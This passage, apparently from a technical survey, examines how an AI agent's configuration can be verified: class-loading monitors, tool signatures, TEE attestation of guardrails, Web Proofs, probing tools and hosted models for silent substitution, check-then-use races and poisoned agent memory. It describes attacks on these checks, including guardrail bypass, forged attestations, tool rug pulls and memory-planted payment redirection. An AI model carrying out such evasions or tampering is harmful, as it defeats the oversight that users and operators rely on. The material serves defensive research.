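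The monitor also flagged harmless classes. In PDFBox, which edits PDF files, it flagged four classes that the program's tests had never triggered. In Ttorrent, a file-sharing program, it flagged 11, 10 of them because the public copies of some packages were built for an older version of Java than the ones in use. The researchers fixed both problems by adding tests and supplying matching packages. They could not fully fix the problem in GraphHopper, a route planner, because one of its packages gives some classes a random name each time. An operator would have to resolve all such cases in advance, because the monitor ends the program when it finds an unknown class.

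The extra time falls mostly at the start, when Java loads most of its classes:

| Program | Added time, including start-up | Added time after start-up |
|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | 24.1% ± 29.2 | 1.0% ± 2.9 |
| Ttorrent | 6.5% ± 46.8 | 0.2% ± 6.7 |
| GraphHopper | 48.7% ± 40.6 | 0.0% ± 19.6 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the overhead after start-up is negligible. Their measurements are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it, because most of the margins of error are larger than the effects. There is still good reason to expect low overhead, since the monitor checks a class once and Java then keeps it in memory.

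That single check also limits the protection. An approved class can still use reflection to replace an agent's prompt, which is data and never passes through the monitor. If the developer included a malicious package by mistake, all its classes would be on the approved list. SBOM.EXE also can't detect hidden classes, which Java generates for some common language features. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no Java technology could intercept them.

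SBOM.EXE may have a further weakness in how it prepares generated classes for hashing. Java can produce the same class with its parts in a different order each time, so SBOM.EXE sorts the bytes of the class before hashing them. Read literally, this means that any two classes with the same bytes in a different order would have the same hash. An attacker might be able to build a harmful class that matched an approved one, but the researchers did not test this.

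### Which changes each system could catch

| System | What it reads | When | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATI, simulation | The model, one tool's function and module names, and the prompt's hash | Once, when a request enters the federation | The organisation whose agent receives the request |
| ATI, released package | A signed report on the model, tools and prompt | At each request, if the agent's token lists approved values | The sender's machine writes the report, and the receiving organisation compares it |
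| ETDI | A tool definition's signature, version and hash | When the client receives a new or updated definition | The user's application |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | A tool's description and parameters | When a tool registers again, or at a periodic scan | The agent's operator, or the tool's provider if it uses the .NET package |
| SBOM.EXE | The code of each Java class, except hidden classes | When Java loads the class | The application's operator |

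If an intruder edited the patcher's memory to remove its instruction to verify changes, only ATI could detect the edit, because none of the other systems reads the prompt. ATI could detect it at the next request, provided that it hashed the copy of the prompt that the model receives. If the patcher were a Java program and the intruder got in the way attackers did with Log4j, SBOM.EXE could have stopped the intruder's code before it reached the prompt, but it would not stop an operator from editing the prompt file.

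ETDI and Microsoft's toolkit could both detect it if a tool's provider rewrote the description of the function that looks up known flaws. But if the provider changed the function's code on its own server to report every package as safe, the hashes would all stay the same and none of the four systems would raise an alert.

The systems read different parts of an agent, so an operator could combine them, but would still control most of the machines that do the checking. For GitHub, ATI's package comes closest to independent evidence, and its weak point is the report from the patcher's machine. Nguyen and Husain suggest having a security chip or a trusted execution environment (TEE) produce that report, but they have not built this.

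## Experiments with agents in hardware-isolated environments

In 2026, two research groups published prototypes that run agents inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the operator cannot forge the evidence with ordinary software. But in both designs, the hardware measures a public program and the agent's owner loads the private prompt afterwards, so an outsider gets no evidence of which prompt the agent follows.

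### A public wrapper around a private agent

A developer who offers an agent online may claim that it has a guardrail, but users cannot verify this. Publishing the whole agent would settle the question, but many developers regard their prompts as trade secrets. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose that the developer publish only a wrapper, a program that contains the guardrail and passes all messages between the agent, its model and its users. One exchange works like this:

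1. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper.
3. A user sends a request, x. The agent prepares a reply, r, and the guardrail checks the agent's steps and the reply.
4. The wrapper computes a hash, d, and the hardware signs it together with the wrapper's measurement.
5. The user verifies the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes d.

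The hash covers both sides of the exchange:

d = Hash(x, r)

The developer therefore cannot attach a valid proof to a different reply.

For the patcher, the guardrail might block each merge until the agent has looked up the package's known flaws. That rule would still apply if someone deleted the prompt's instruction to verify changes, because the wrapper stands between the agent and its tools. GitHub could confirm that the rule was in force without seeing the prompt.

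Jin and colleagues tried the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and answer messages on chat services such as Telegram. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model and ran in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that Amazon offers on its rented servers. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. The researchers then tampered with different parts of the system:

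| What they changed | What gave the change away | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement differed from the expected one | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | The hash d no longer matched | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and digital signatures should catch every such change, so these results mainly confirm that the researchers put the parts together correctly. They did not test changes to the private agent, because the design allows the developer to make them.

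Each step took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE, mostly because of encryption and the extra relays for network traffic. An average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1 in one test and 2.4 instead of 1.9 in the other. Loki's fact check took 20 seconds instead of 16. Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds.

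The hourly cost rose more steeply, from $0.0104 to $0.192 (18.5 times as much), because Nitro Enclaves keeps the agent's entire system in memory, which requires a larger machine. Over a 30-day month, the bill would be about $138 instead of $7.50. An operator whose agent already needed a large machine would pay a smaller premium.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The hardware measures the wrapper but not the agent, so the developer could restart the TEE with a different prompt and the measurement would stay the same. Users would receive valid proofs from both versions. The design protects the guardrail against runtime modification (T4), but not the agent's configuration.

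The guardrail also makes mistakes. In the tests, Llama Guard detected only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it labelled unsafe were harmless. Loki detected 81% of false claims, but 29% of the claims it labelled false were true. A dishonest developer could exploit such errors, because the guardrail's code is public and the developer can test replies against it until one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets misleading advice past its guardrail and presents it with a valid proof.

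The attestation covered only part of the guardrail. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so users could tell from the wrapper's code which service it called but could not verify what that service was running. The researchers leave it to users to decide whether to trust such services.

A flaw in the wrapper could void the guarantee. The private agent runs inside the same TEE as the guardrail, and if it could execute arbitrary commands there, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other text that cannot run as code. This would prevent the most direct kind of bypass but would also rule out agents with their own private tools.

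The Telegram version has a further gap because its proof covers the reply but not the request. A developer could present a genuine reply to one question as the answer to another. The risk is greatest for short replies such as "yes" and smaller when the reply restates the question. For all these reasons, the researchers warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

### An agent split across protected virtual machines

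The maker of an agent that runs on a phone may want to keep its prompt and model secret from the phone's other software and even from the phone's owner. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such devices. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension to Arm processors that lets a device run virtual machines whose memory the device's operating system cannot read or change.

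AgenTEE puts the agent's program, its model and each outside application in separate virtual machines, which verify each other's attestations before exchanging messages through protected shared memory. An intruder who took over a travel-booking application, for instance, could not write to the agent's memory or alter the model's weights. However, a malicious package inside the agent's own virtual machine could still replace the prompt. The trusted base is also smaller than usual because it relies on about 27,000 lines of firmware and excludes the hypervisor, the roughly 300,000 lines of software that manage virtual machines.

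No commercial device with CCA was available, so the researchers used an experimental version of it on the Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer. They built a chatbot and a trip planner and ran each with two small models. The table shows the median time per query across nine typical queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Increase over processes |
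|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 s | 96.3 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 s | 284.9 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 s | 169.0 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 s | 473.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% |

The paper gives 4.1% for the last row, but the times it reports work out to 4.9%. Compared with ordinary virtual machines, the hardware protection added only 1.1% to 2.5%. The long waits are due to the slow board, and Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype cannot be used to predict exact performance on commercial hardware.

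These tests measured only speed. The researchers did not attack the system, and their security argument assumes that CCA works as Arm intends. The argument also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect signs, such as timing, that can reveal what a processor is doing.

### Why attesting secret code proves little

In AgenTEE, each virtual machine starts from a public image. The owner of a component checks the attestation for that image and then sends the secret prompt, code or model over an encrypted connection. This works well for the owner, who knows what was sent. A user or a service such as GitHub learns only that the public image started, because the attestation would be the same for any prompt.

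Measuring the secret part as well would not be enough. Suppose the patcher's operator built the prompt into the program and gave GitHub the measurement, but not the code. GitHub would see the same 64 characters in every attestation and could not tell whether they came from an agent that checks packages carefully or one that merges everything. The verifier in Jin and colleagues' design can interpret the measurement only because anyone can read the wrapper's code and compute the expected value from it.

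GitHub could still tell from an unchanged measurement that the operator had started the same program as last time. That might reassure a client who had already tested the agent thoroughly. But the secret program could accept new instructions after starting.

Someone the client trusts could inspect the code and the prompt confidentially, build the program and publish its measurement. Jin and colleagues consider this impractical for agents that work across many platforms, because no auditor has everyone's trust. Their wrapper doesn't need an auditor because it puts the rule that matters to users in the public part. Users still have to judge how good the public guardrail is, and the researchers expect most to rely on experts who have tested it.

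A wrapper could also hash the private prompt when loading it and include the hash in every attestation, though neither prototype does this. Users could then tell that the prompt had changed without being able to read it, and an inspector could vouch for a particular hash.

### Restoring an earlier state

Even with sound hardware and public code, the operator controls when the machine runs and what data it loads from storage. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a TEE can prevent the host's other software from editing an agent's stored notes, but the operator can interrupt the TEE and restore an earlier saved state. Suppose the patcher notes on Tuesday that a new version of a package is malicious. An operator who restores Monday's state erases that warning without forging anything. The operator could also start two copies from the same state and give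 them different information.

Several systems defend against this by having other machines track the latest state, so that a TEE can recognise an outdated one. A public blockchain can serve the same purpose, but according to Allen and colleagues, research has found that developers often integrate blockchains incorrectly and that correct integration can slow the system considerably.

A TEE can also restrict an agent to material from authenticated sources, which prevents an impostor from supplying false notes. But it cannot detect hostile text in a genuine source. If the source is a social network, for example, anyone with an account can write a post that the agent will later read.

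### Why the proof stops at a hosted model

OpenClaw's model ran on OpenAI's servers, outside the TEE. The wrapper could prove that it had called OpenAI's API, but not what OpenAI's servers did with the request. To attest the model, the provider would have to run it in a TEE and pass the evidence to customers. *VET Your Agent* points out that this would mean changing the provider's systems, which an agent's operator cannot do.

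Purely mathematical proofs of a computation are also possible, but far too slow for large models. The same paper cites a time of about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model.

VET instead authenticates the conversation with the provider. A recording of an encrypted web session can't prove to an outsider that the messages are real, because the operator's machine has the same session keys as the server and could have written both sides. In a Web Proof, the operator shares the work of encryption with a notary, an independent server, so that neither can complete the session alone. The notary signs a commitment to the messages without being able to read them. The operator can then reveal parts of the session, such as the model's reply, while hiding others, such as the account password.

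A quicker alternative is a TEE proxy, a relay that runs in a TEE and signs the messages it passes on. It has to handle them unencrypted, so a break in the TEE could expose prompts and passwords. VET's researchers recommend it mainly for public data such as prices. They measured both methods with short messages of fixed size:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
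|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Early in a conversation, the overhead of Web Proofs is below three times a direct call, which the paper describes as typical. The overhead grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, and by the 32nd message four of the five models exceeded that level. The researchers also built a trading agent that proved each decision. Decisions took 5.8 seconds on average with Web Proofs and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy, which is fast enough for an agent that trades only periodically.

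Web Proofs could help detect runtime modification, because they cover the request that left the machine. If someone had changed the patcher's prompt in memory, the changed prompt would be in that request, and GitHub could compare it with the registered one. This would work only if the operator revealed the prompt, which operators with proprietary prompts may refuse to do. The operator could also ask the model the same question several times and show only the most convenient answer, or reuse an old proof, since the design does not guarantee freshness. If the notary helped the operator, the two could forge a conversation.

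The proof also depends on the provider behaving correctly. For instance, it shows that a reply came from Anthropic's address, but not which weights produced the reply or whether the provider added its own instructions to the prompt.

In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that the provider return a signature over a hash of the request and a hash of the reply. The client can add a nonce to its request. If a reseller altered the request or the reply, the hashes would no longer match. Resellers are a real concern. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. An intermediary with a legitimate reason to rewrite a request, such as filling in default settings, can add its own signed receipt.

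Guan states that a signed exchange does not prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden prompt. A provider could receive the patcher's request, add a paragraph of instructions, run a cheaper model and sign the original request with the resulting reply, and both hashes would be correct. AEX also requires providers to adopt it, whereas Web Proofs work with existing services. The prototype passed all 60 automated tests and typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds for verification, but it used a simulated provider with no language model.

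An operator who wants to attest the model therefore has to run one whose weights are available, on a machine with a TEE. *VET Your Agent* estimates that this takes up to 1.3 times as long as running the model unprotected. A verifier could then compare a hash of the weights with a published one, if the hardware producing the evidence is sound.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Anyone who obtains the key a TEE uses to sign its evidence can attest anything, including an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. Researchers have repeatedly shown since late 2024 that this is a practical danger, in attacks on Intel's SGX, which protects single processes, and on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. All three encrypt the contents of the computer's memory.

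BadRAM exploited memory modules that misreport their own size. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes a statement from BadRAM's discoverers that they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine that AMD's technology protected. AMD responded with new firmware that checks the memory at start-up. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, attestation reports now show whether the check has run, so a verifier can reject machines that have not run it.

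Battering RAM got around that kind of check with a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory, behaves normally while the computer starts and turns malicious later, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says maintenance staff in a data centre could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

Using a board that only observes memory traffic, WireTap extracted the key that signs SGX attestations. This took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the approach to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with a fully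 up-to-date attestation status, and could then sign reports for unprotected software. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The attack also affects attested models. Chuang and colleagues presented a valid attestation from another computer's Nvidia graphics processor as their own, while running their workload without protection. An operator could falsely claim in the same way that a particular model was running in protected hardware.

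The latest of these attacks, DDRop, makes the processor read old data as if it were current. Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google used it to take full control of virtual machines protected by Intel TDX and to forge attestations, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's technology.

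| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Products affected | Signing keys exposed? | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Physical, or control of the operating system if the memory module's settings are unlocked | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors | No, but the researchers faked reports | AMD released firmware updates |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Within reach on Intel SGX, according to Intel | Out of scope |
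| WireTap, October 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Yes | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Yes, on Intel; on AMD, keys belonging to software in a virtual machine | Out of scope |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | The researchers forged attestations on Intel TDX | Out of scope |

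Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues describe the move to deterministic encryption as a trade-off that let Intel increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

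Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as defects. Intel says that its memory encryption never offered full protection against someone with physical access, and that it will not issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. It also says that an integrity feature on newer Xeon processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It has also indicated that a software update cannot repair the encryption in existing processors. AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM, according to its notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

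The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other software on the machine. A developer who rents a server from Amazon, as Jin and colleagues did, has no opportunity to open it. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs so that their users need not trust the machine's owner. GitHub would be such a user if the patcher's operator ran the agent on its own server. The operator would have unlimited physical access, and the equipment for a physical attack would cost less than the server.

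### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks on AMD processors published in 2026 require only control of the host software that runs the protected virtual machines, so the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks does not cover them. A cloud company or an operator with its own server has this control, but a customer who rents a single virtual machine does not.

StackWarp is the most relevant to runtime modification because it lets the host interfere with a protected virtual machine while it runs. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center used it to run their own code inside such a machine. An intruder who could do this could replace an agent's prompt after the start-up measurement. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates.

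Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, prevents the processor from setting up its protections properly while making it report that nothing is wrong. It succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers forged attestation reports and also switched on debug mode after a virtual machine had passed attestation. In the second case, the verifier's report would have been accurate when the hardware signed it but false soon afterward. AMD also released firmware updates for this flaw. *Mior* (2026), published in September by the research project XCA, describes a related attack that can also forge valid reports.

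Once a flaw is fixed, a verifier can normally guard against it by refusing reports from machines with old firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) undermines that defence for AMD's EPYC Milan processors by using software alone to extract the secret seed from which a chip derives its signing keys. Someone with that seed could sign a report that falsely showed up-to-date firmware. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software read data from protected virtual machines without forging a report. That data could include an agent's secret prompt or private key.

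### Trusting the place as well as the chip

Since the memory encryption will not change soon, researchers and vendors advise verifiers to consider where a machine is and who guards it. Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control by showing which certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a processor is in a recognised data centre, or that accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they are responsible for.

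GitHub could adopt such a rule and accept merges only from agents on machines that a named cloud company had endorsed. The patcher's operator could no longer use its own server, and GitHub would have to trust the cloud company's staff and the security of its buildings. The rule would help against physical attacks by the operator, but not against a cloud company that used one of the software attacks.

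The client also has to be connected to the endorsed machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can let a client verify a genuine TEE and then divert the encrypted connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). None of the seven methods they tested for tying the evidence to the connection prevented this.

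## Measurements of changes that leave the configuration hash the same

A remote tool or hosted model can change while every hash comparison still succeeds, so researchers have tried to detect such changes by sending test inputs to the tool or model and examining the replies.

### Tools that answer differently behind the same definition

A provider planning a rug pull can leave a tool's definition alone and change only the code on its server, which ETDI and Microsoft's toolkit would miss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, identify a tool by its behaviour instead. Their system works like this:

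1. When the operator approves a tool, ProbeID generates test inputs, called probes, from the tool's list of parameters. It sends them to the tool and stores the answers.
2. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID sends it a secret selection of the stored probes. It scores the difference between each new answer and the stored one from 0 (identical) to 1.
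4. It averages the scores. If several tools claim to be the approved one, it picks the tool with the lowest average, provided that the average is low enough and clearly lower than the next tool's. Otherwise it refuses to choose.

The researchers prove how many probes are enough to pick the right tool:

m > (2/γ²) log(2(n+k)/δ)

- m is the number of probes.
- γ is the margin, or how much higher a wrong tool's average score would be than the right tool's.
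- n is the number of tools in the registry, and k is the number of copycats that someone has added.
- δ is the accepted probability of a wrong choice.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose half of the stored probes for the patcher's lookup tool name packages with known flaws. A copycat that reports every package as safe would get that half wrong. If each wrong answer scores 1, the margin is 0.5. With ten candidates in total and an accepted error of 5%, the formula gives:

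m > (2/0.25) × log(2 × 10/0.05) = 8 × log(400) ≈ 47.9

So 48 probes are enough, and even 100 candidates would require only 67. The margin matters far more, since ProbeID would need 1,199 probes if the copycat gave wrong answers to only a tenth of them.

The proof assumes that ProbeID draws the probes at random, that the answers don't depend on one another, and that the genuine tool is among the candidates. The last assumption fails after a rug pull because the altered tool is the only candidate, so ProbeID relies on the limit for the average score. For a margin of 0.5, the result for a single candidate requires 30 probes.

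### How often real tools change

Chen and colleagues also followed real tools over time. They selected 18 MCP servers from public registries, favouring reputable publishers and popular servers that anyone could query without an account. They fixed the servers' exact versions and recorded answers from 59 tools on the 16 servers that worked. Over the next 77 days they sent the same inputs eleven more times. Seven tools (12%) changed by more than their normal variation, although no server's version number had changed:

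- Three belonged to a weather service and returned new weather data.
- One recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its difference score rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.
- Three returned different error messages after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers use a separate library to check inputs and accept a wide range of its versions, so the reinstallation probably fetched a different one.

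The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. The last group matters most for registration, because an operator who records a version number may assume that it guarantees the same behaviour from the tool. The sample excluded paid tools and any that write data, so the 12% is not an estimate for MCP tools in general.

When applied to the final round, one of ProbeID's settings refused only three of the seven tools that had changed. It also refused one tool outside that group, which had timed out. Three of the four changed tools that it accepted had just one stored probe each, too few for any answer to count as a mismatch.

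### What ProbeID did for an agent

The researchers tested ProbeID with an agent running Qwen2.5-32B on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. They replaced four servers, which did jobs such as unit conversion and medical calculations, with altered versions that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. They then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find which values had been wrong. A task counts as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

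| Condition | Calls compared | Wrong values | Tainted tasks | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine tools, no check | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Genuine tools, ProbeID | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered tools, no check | 1,476 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered tools, ProbeID | 1,159 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The number of tainted tasks was the same in all three runs of each condition. But with only 16 tasks, the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 13 to 63 percentage points. By the benchmark's measure, the agent succeeded at every task in all four conditions, so an operator who checked only whether tasks were completed would have had no sign that the values were wrong.

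All 20 wrong values that ProbeID missed came from two tools. One calculates a property of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used invented names, so both versions of the tool returned a message that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts several units at once, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which involved an altered conversion. More probes of the same kind would not have helped, because the margin was zero for both tools.

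The patcher's lookup tool could have the same problem. A working tool and one that always reports safety would both return "no known flaws" for invented package names, so the operator would have to add probes that name packages with known flaws. The stored answers would also go out of date whenever someone discovered a new flaw, and a strict check would then reject a tool that was working properly.

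ProbeID sent about 500 probes per check in this test, for a total of 126,428 in the run with altered tools. The researchers later repeated that run with a simpler comparison that treats any difference as a complete mismatch. With at most 32 probes per check, it used only 8,412 probes in total, let through 22 wrong values and left 8 tasks tainted. The simpler comparison works well for tools that always give the same answer, but poorly for tools whose answers vary.

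An attacker who learns the probes can evade both versions by making a tool answer the probes correctly and give false answers to other inputs. A tool that rarely gives false answers may also evade detection. In a separate test, replacements that changed the answer to one input in twenty passed on 14 of 22 tools, even when ProbeID used every stored probe. If a tool answers correctly but secretly copies the user's data elsewhere, its answers contain no sign of the copying.

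### Models that change behind the same name

Auditors of hosted models use a similar approach. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, the audit of unofficial resellers that Guan cites, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two of the services offered GPT-5, but the replies most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

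Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. It wrongly flagged the honest endpoints as substituted 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. False flags at that 3% rate would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. They still treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof of which model is running.

A correct match also doesn't guarantee the same performance. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% through Google's own interface to about 37% through these services. The audit could not establish what was different about them.

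A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all their replies together, so the test first adjusts for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look out of place.

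The evaluation covered 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When one reply in ten came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

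Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions once the researchers calibrated them to accept the same range of honest settings. One was Model Equality Testing, which compares the wording of two sets of replies. The other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test can wrongly report a substitution when a provider adds its own system prompt, because the extra instructions change the wording of the replies. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead records which tool a model picks when offered several that do the same job, such as three calendars. Models differ in which tool they tend to pick. With 20 such situations, each repeated 50 times, the test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. When the researchers added system prompts, it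 wrongly reported a substitution 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank-based test.

That robustness is also a drawback for anyone checking whether an agent still follows its registered prompt. A provider that quietly adds a paragraph of instructions has changed what the patcher's model reads, but AgentProv is meant to ignore that kind of change. The text tests might detect it but could not distinguish it from a new model. An auditor could use both kinds of test and treat a disagreement between them as a sign of a hidden prompt. On commercial endpoints, Wang and colleagues found that such disagreements were consistent with separate evidence, from token counts, that prompts had been added.

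Providers can also run the right model at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper and may reduce its quality. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares pairs of providers that offered the same model at different precisions. Eight queries were enough to tell one pair apart perfectly, but another pair scored only 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different companies ran the two endpoints in each pair, so something other than precision may have caused the differences.

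The patcher's operator could apply few of these tests to Anthropic. *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, and AgentProv requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, that copy is the vendor's official service, so the operator could check a reseller against Anthropic but would have no independent reference for checking Anthropic's own service.

### Files that change between reading and acting

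An agent can also go wrong when something changes after the agent has read it. The patcher might read a proposed upgrade, find it safe and merge it a few seconds later. If someone alters the upgrade in between, the patcher will merge code it never checked. Access tokens have the same gap between check and use, but here the agent does the checking.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured how often agents' tasks contain such gaps. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks from an existing set of office, banking, travel and messaging jobs. They read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and marked the task as vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. They marked 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable.

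They tried three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's request to discourage risky sequences. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring.** A program compared the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.
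- **Fusing tools.** The program combined a risky pair of calls into one, so that the agent did not stop to think between them. The average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed task runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That would be about eight tasks before and five after, too few to say much about the size of the effect. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers did not attack the agent, so the results concern opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks.

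Fusing tools is the most promising of the three because it does not depend on recognising an attack, although it still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds. The patcher would be safer with a merge tool that takes the hash of the upgrade the agent reviewed and merges only that upgrade. That would move the final check to the repository, where the change takes effect.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveys 39 papers and argues that these races and the threats from changes to MCP tools are the same problem. In both, an agent relies on something it validated earlier without checking that it is still valid. Researchers nevertheless study the two separately and use different terms.

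### False entries in an agent's notes

A change to a file matters only if the agent is using that file, but a false entry in the agent's stored notes can affect its work weeks later. If an attacker gets the patcher to note that the repaired version of a package breaks the build, the patcher might keep choosing the vulnerable version from then on, even though nobody has changed its prompt.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026, a different group from ProbeID's) followed such entries from the first session to their consequences. In one example, a supplier's PDF contains a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details but not the expiry date, and in July it sends money to an old account.

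The benchmark has 310 cases, each with three stages:

1. In the Write stage, the agent meets the malicious content during an ordinary task. The researchers check whether it ends up in the notes.
2. In the Execute stage, a user gives the agent a new and harmless task. The attack succeeds only if the agent recalls the entry, follows it and causes the harm defined for that case, such as sending data to an outside service.
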